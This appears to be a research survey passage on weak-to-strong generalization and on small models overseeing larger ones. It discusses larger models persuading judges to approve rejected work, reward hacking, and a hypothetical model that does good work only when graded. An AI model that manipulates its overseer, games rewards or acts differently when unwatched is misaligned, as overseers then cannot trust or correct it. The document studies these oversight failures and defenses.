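In *weak-to-strong generalization*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a strong model trains on labels produced by a weaker one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues found that a model at the level of GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor, a model at the level of GPT-2, and recover a substantial part of the gap between them. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a strong model that scores 70% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap.

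The usual explanation is that the strong model already has most of the ability it needs, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in a simplified mathematical setting. The strong model improves only if its earlier training has put it close enough to a good solution, and its improvement then levels off at a limit set by the weak supervisor's bias. Random mistakes in the labels can cancel out, but the strong model learns the supervisor's consistent mistakes as if they were part of the task.

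*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove the weak model's bad labels before training the strong model. It uses a small set of examples with known answers to train a predictor of when the weak model is right, then trains the strong model only on labels predicted to be correct. This depends on having some correct answers from an outside source and on new examples resembling the ones with known answers.

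Training a strong model on a weak model's labels avoids the problem of persuasion, because the weak model doesn't read arguments from the strong one. However, the method requires access to the strong model's weights, and it assumes that the strong model will apply its abilities to the task the labels describe.

### Influence in the other direction

The central objection to small overseers is that the larger model can also influence its overseer. Smith and colleagues found that AI agents could turn an overseer's rejection into an approval. If a small model can learn which words influence a larger one, the larger model can learn the same about a small overseer, and it is more capable to begin with.

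Training makes this worse, because the larger model gets thousands of attempts to convince the same judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. A trick that works on a few training examples could therefore mislead the judge on many others.

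A wider gap in ability should also help the larger model. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the model they oversaw grew stronger.

### Giving the overseer less to decide

The best defense against a persuasive larger model is to limit what it can argue about. The overseer can answer one question, such as whether the code passed its tests or whether a quoted sentence appears in the source, rather than judge whether the larger model's whole plan is wise. Outside evidence lets the overseer answer without relying on the larger model's account, and fixed rules in the software apply however persuasive the larger model is.

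Each part of this reply has some support. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, giving the aggregators access to the original record eliminated their errors. In Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' tests, a judge that could read the source did at least as well without a debate as a judge that heard a debate but couldn't see the source. A small model should probably read the evidence before any arguments, if the evidence is short enough for it to read. The word limit on critics is a good example of a fixed rule, since software enforced it regardless of what the critics argued.

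An overseer that checks only whether the tests passed will approve code that passes them but does something harmful elsewhere. The evidence an overseer needs may be missing, or the larger model may have produced it, as when it writes both the code and the tests. For judgments such as whether a research direction is promising, there may be no independent evidence at all.

An operator can't assume that a fixed rule will help just because it sounds sensible. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Another of their rules made the solver write its work in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the rule. Showing the judge two solutions to compare, which seems easier than grading one, led to faster reward hacking.

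None of this shows what a small overseer could do about hidden bad intent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues came closest by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test. It also favors the overseer, because following the instruction reduced the solver's reward from the start. A model that did good work whenever the judge graded it and bad work elsewhere would lose no reward.
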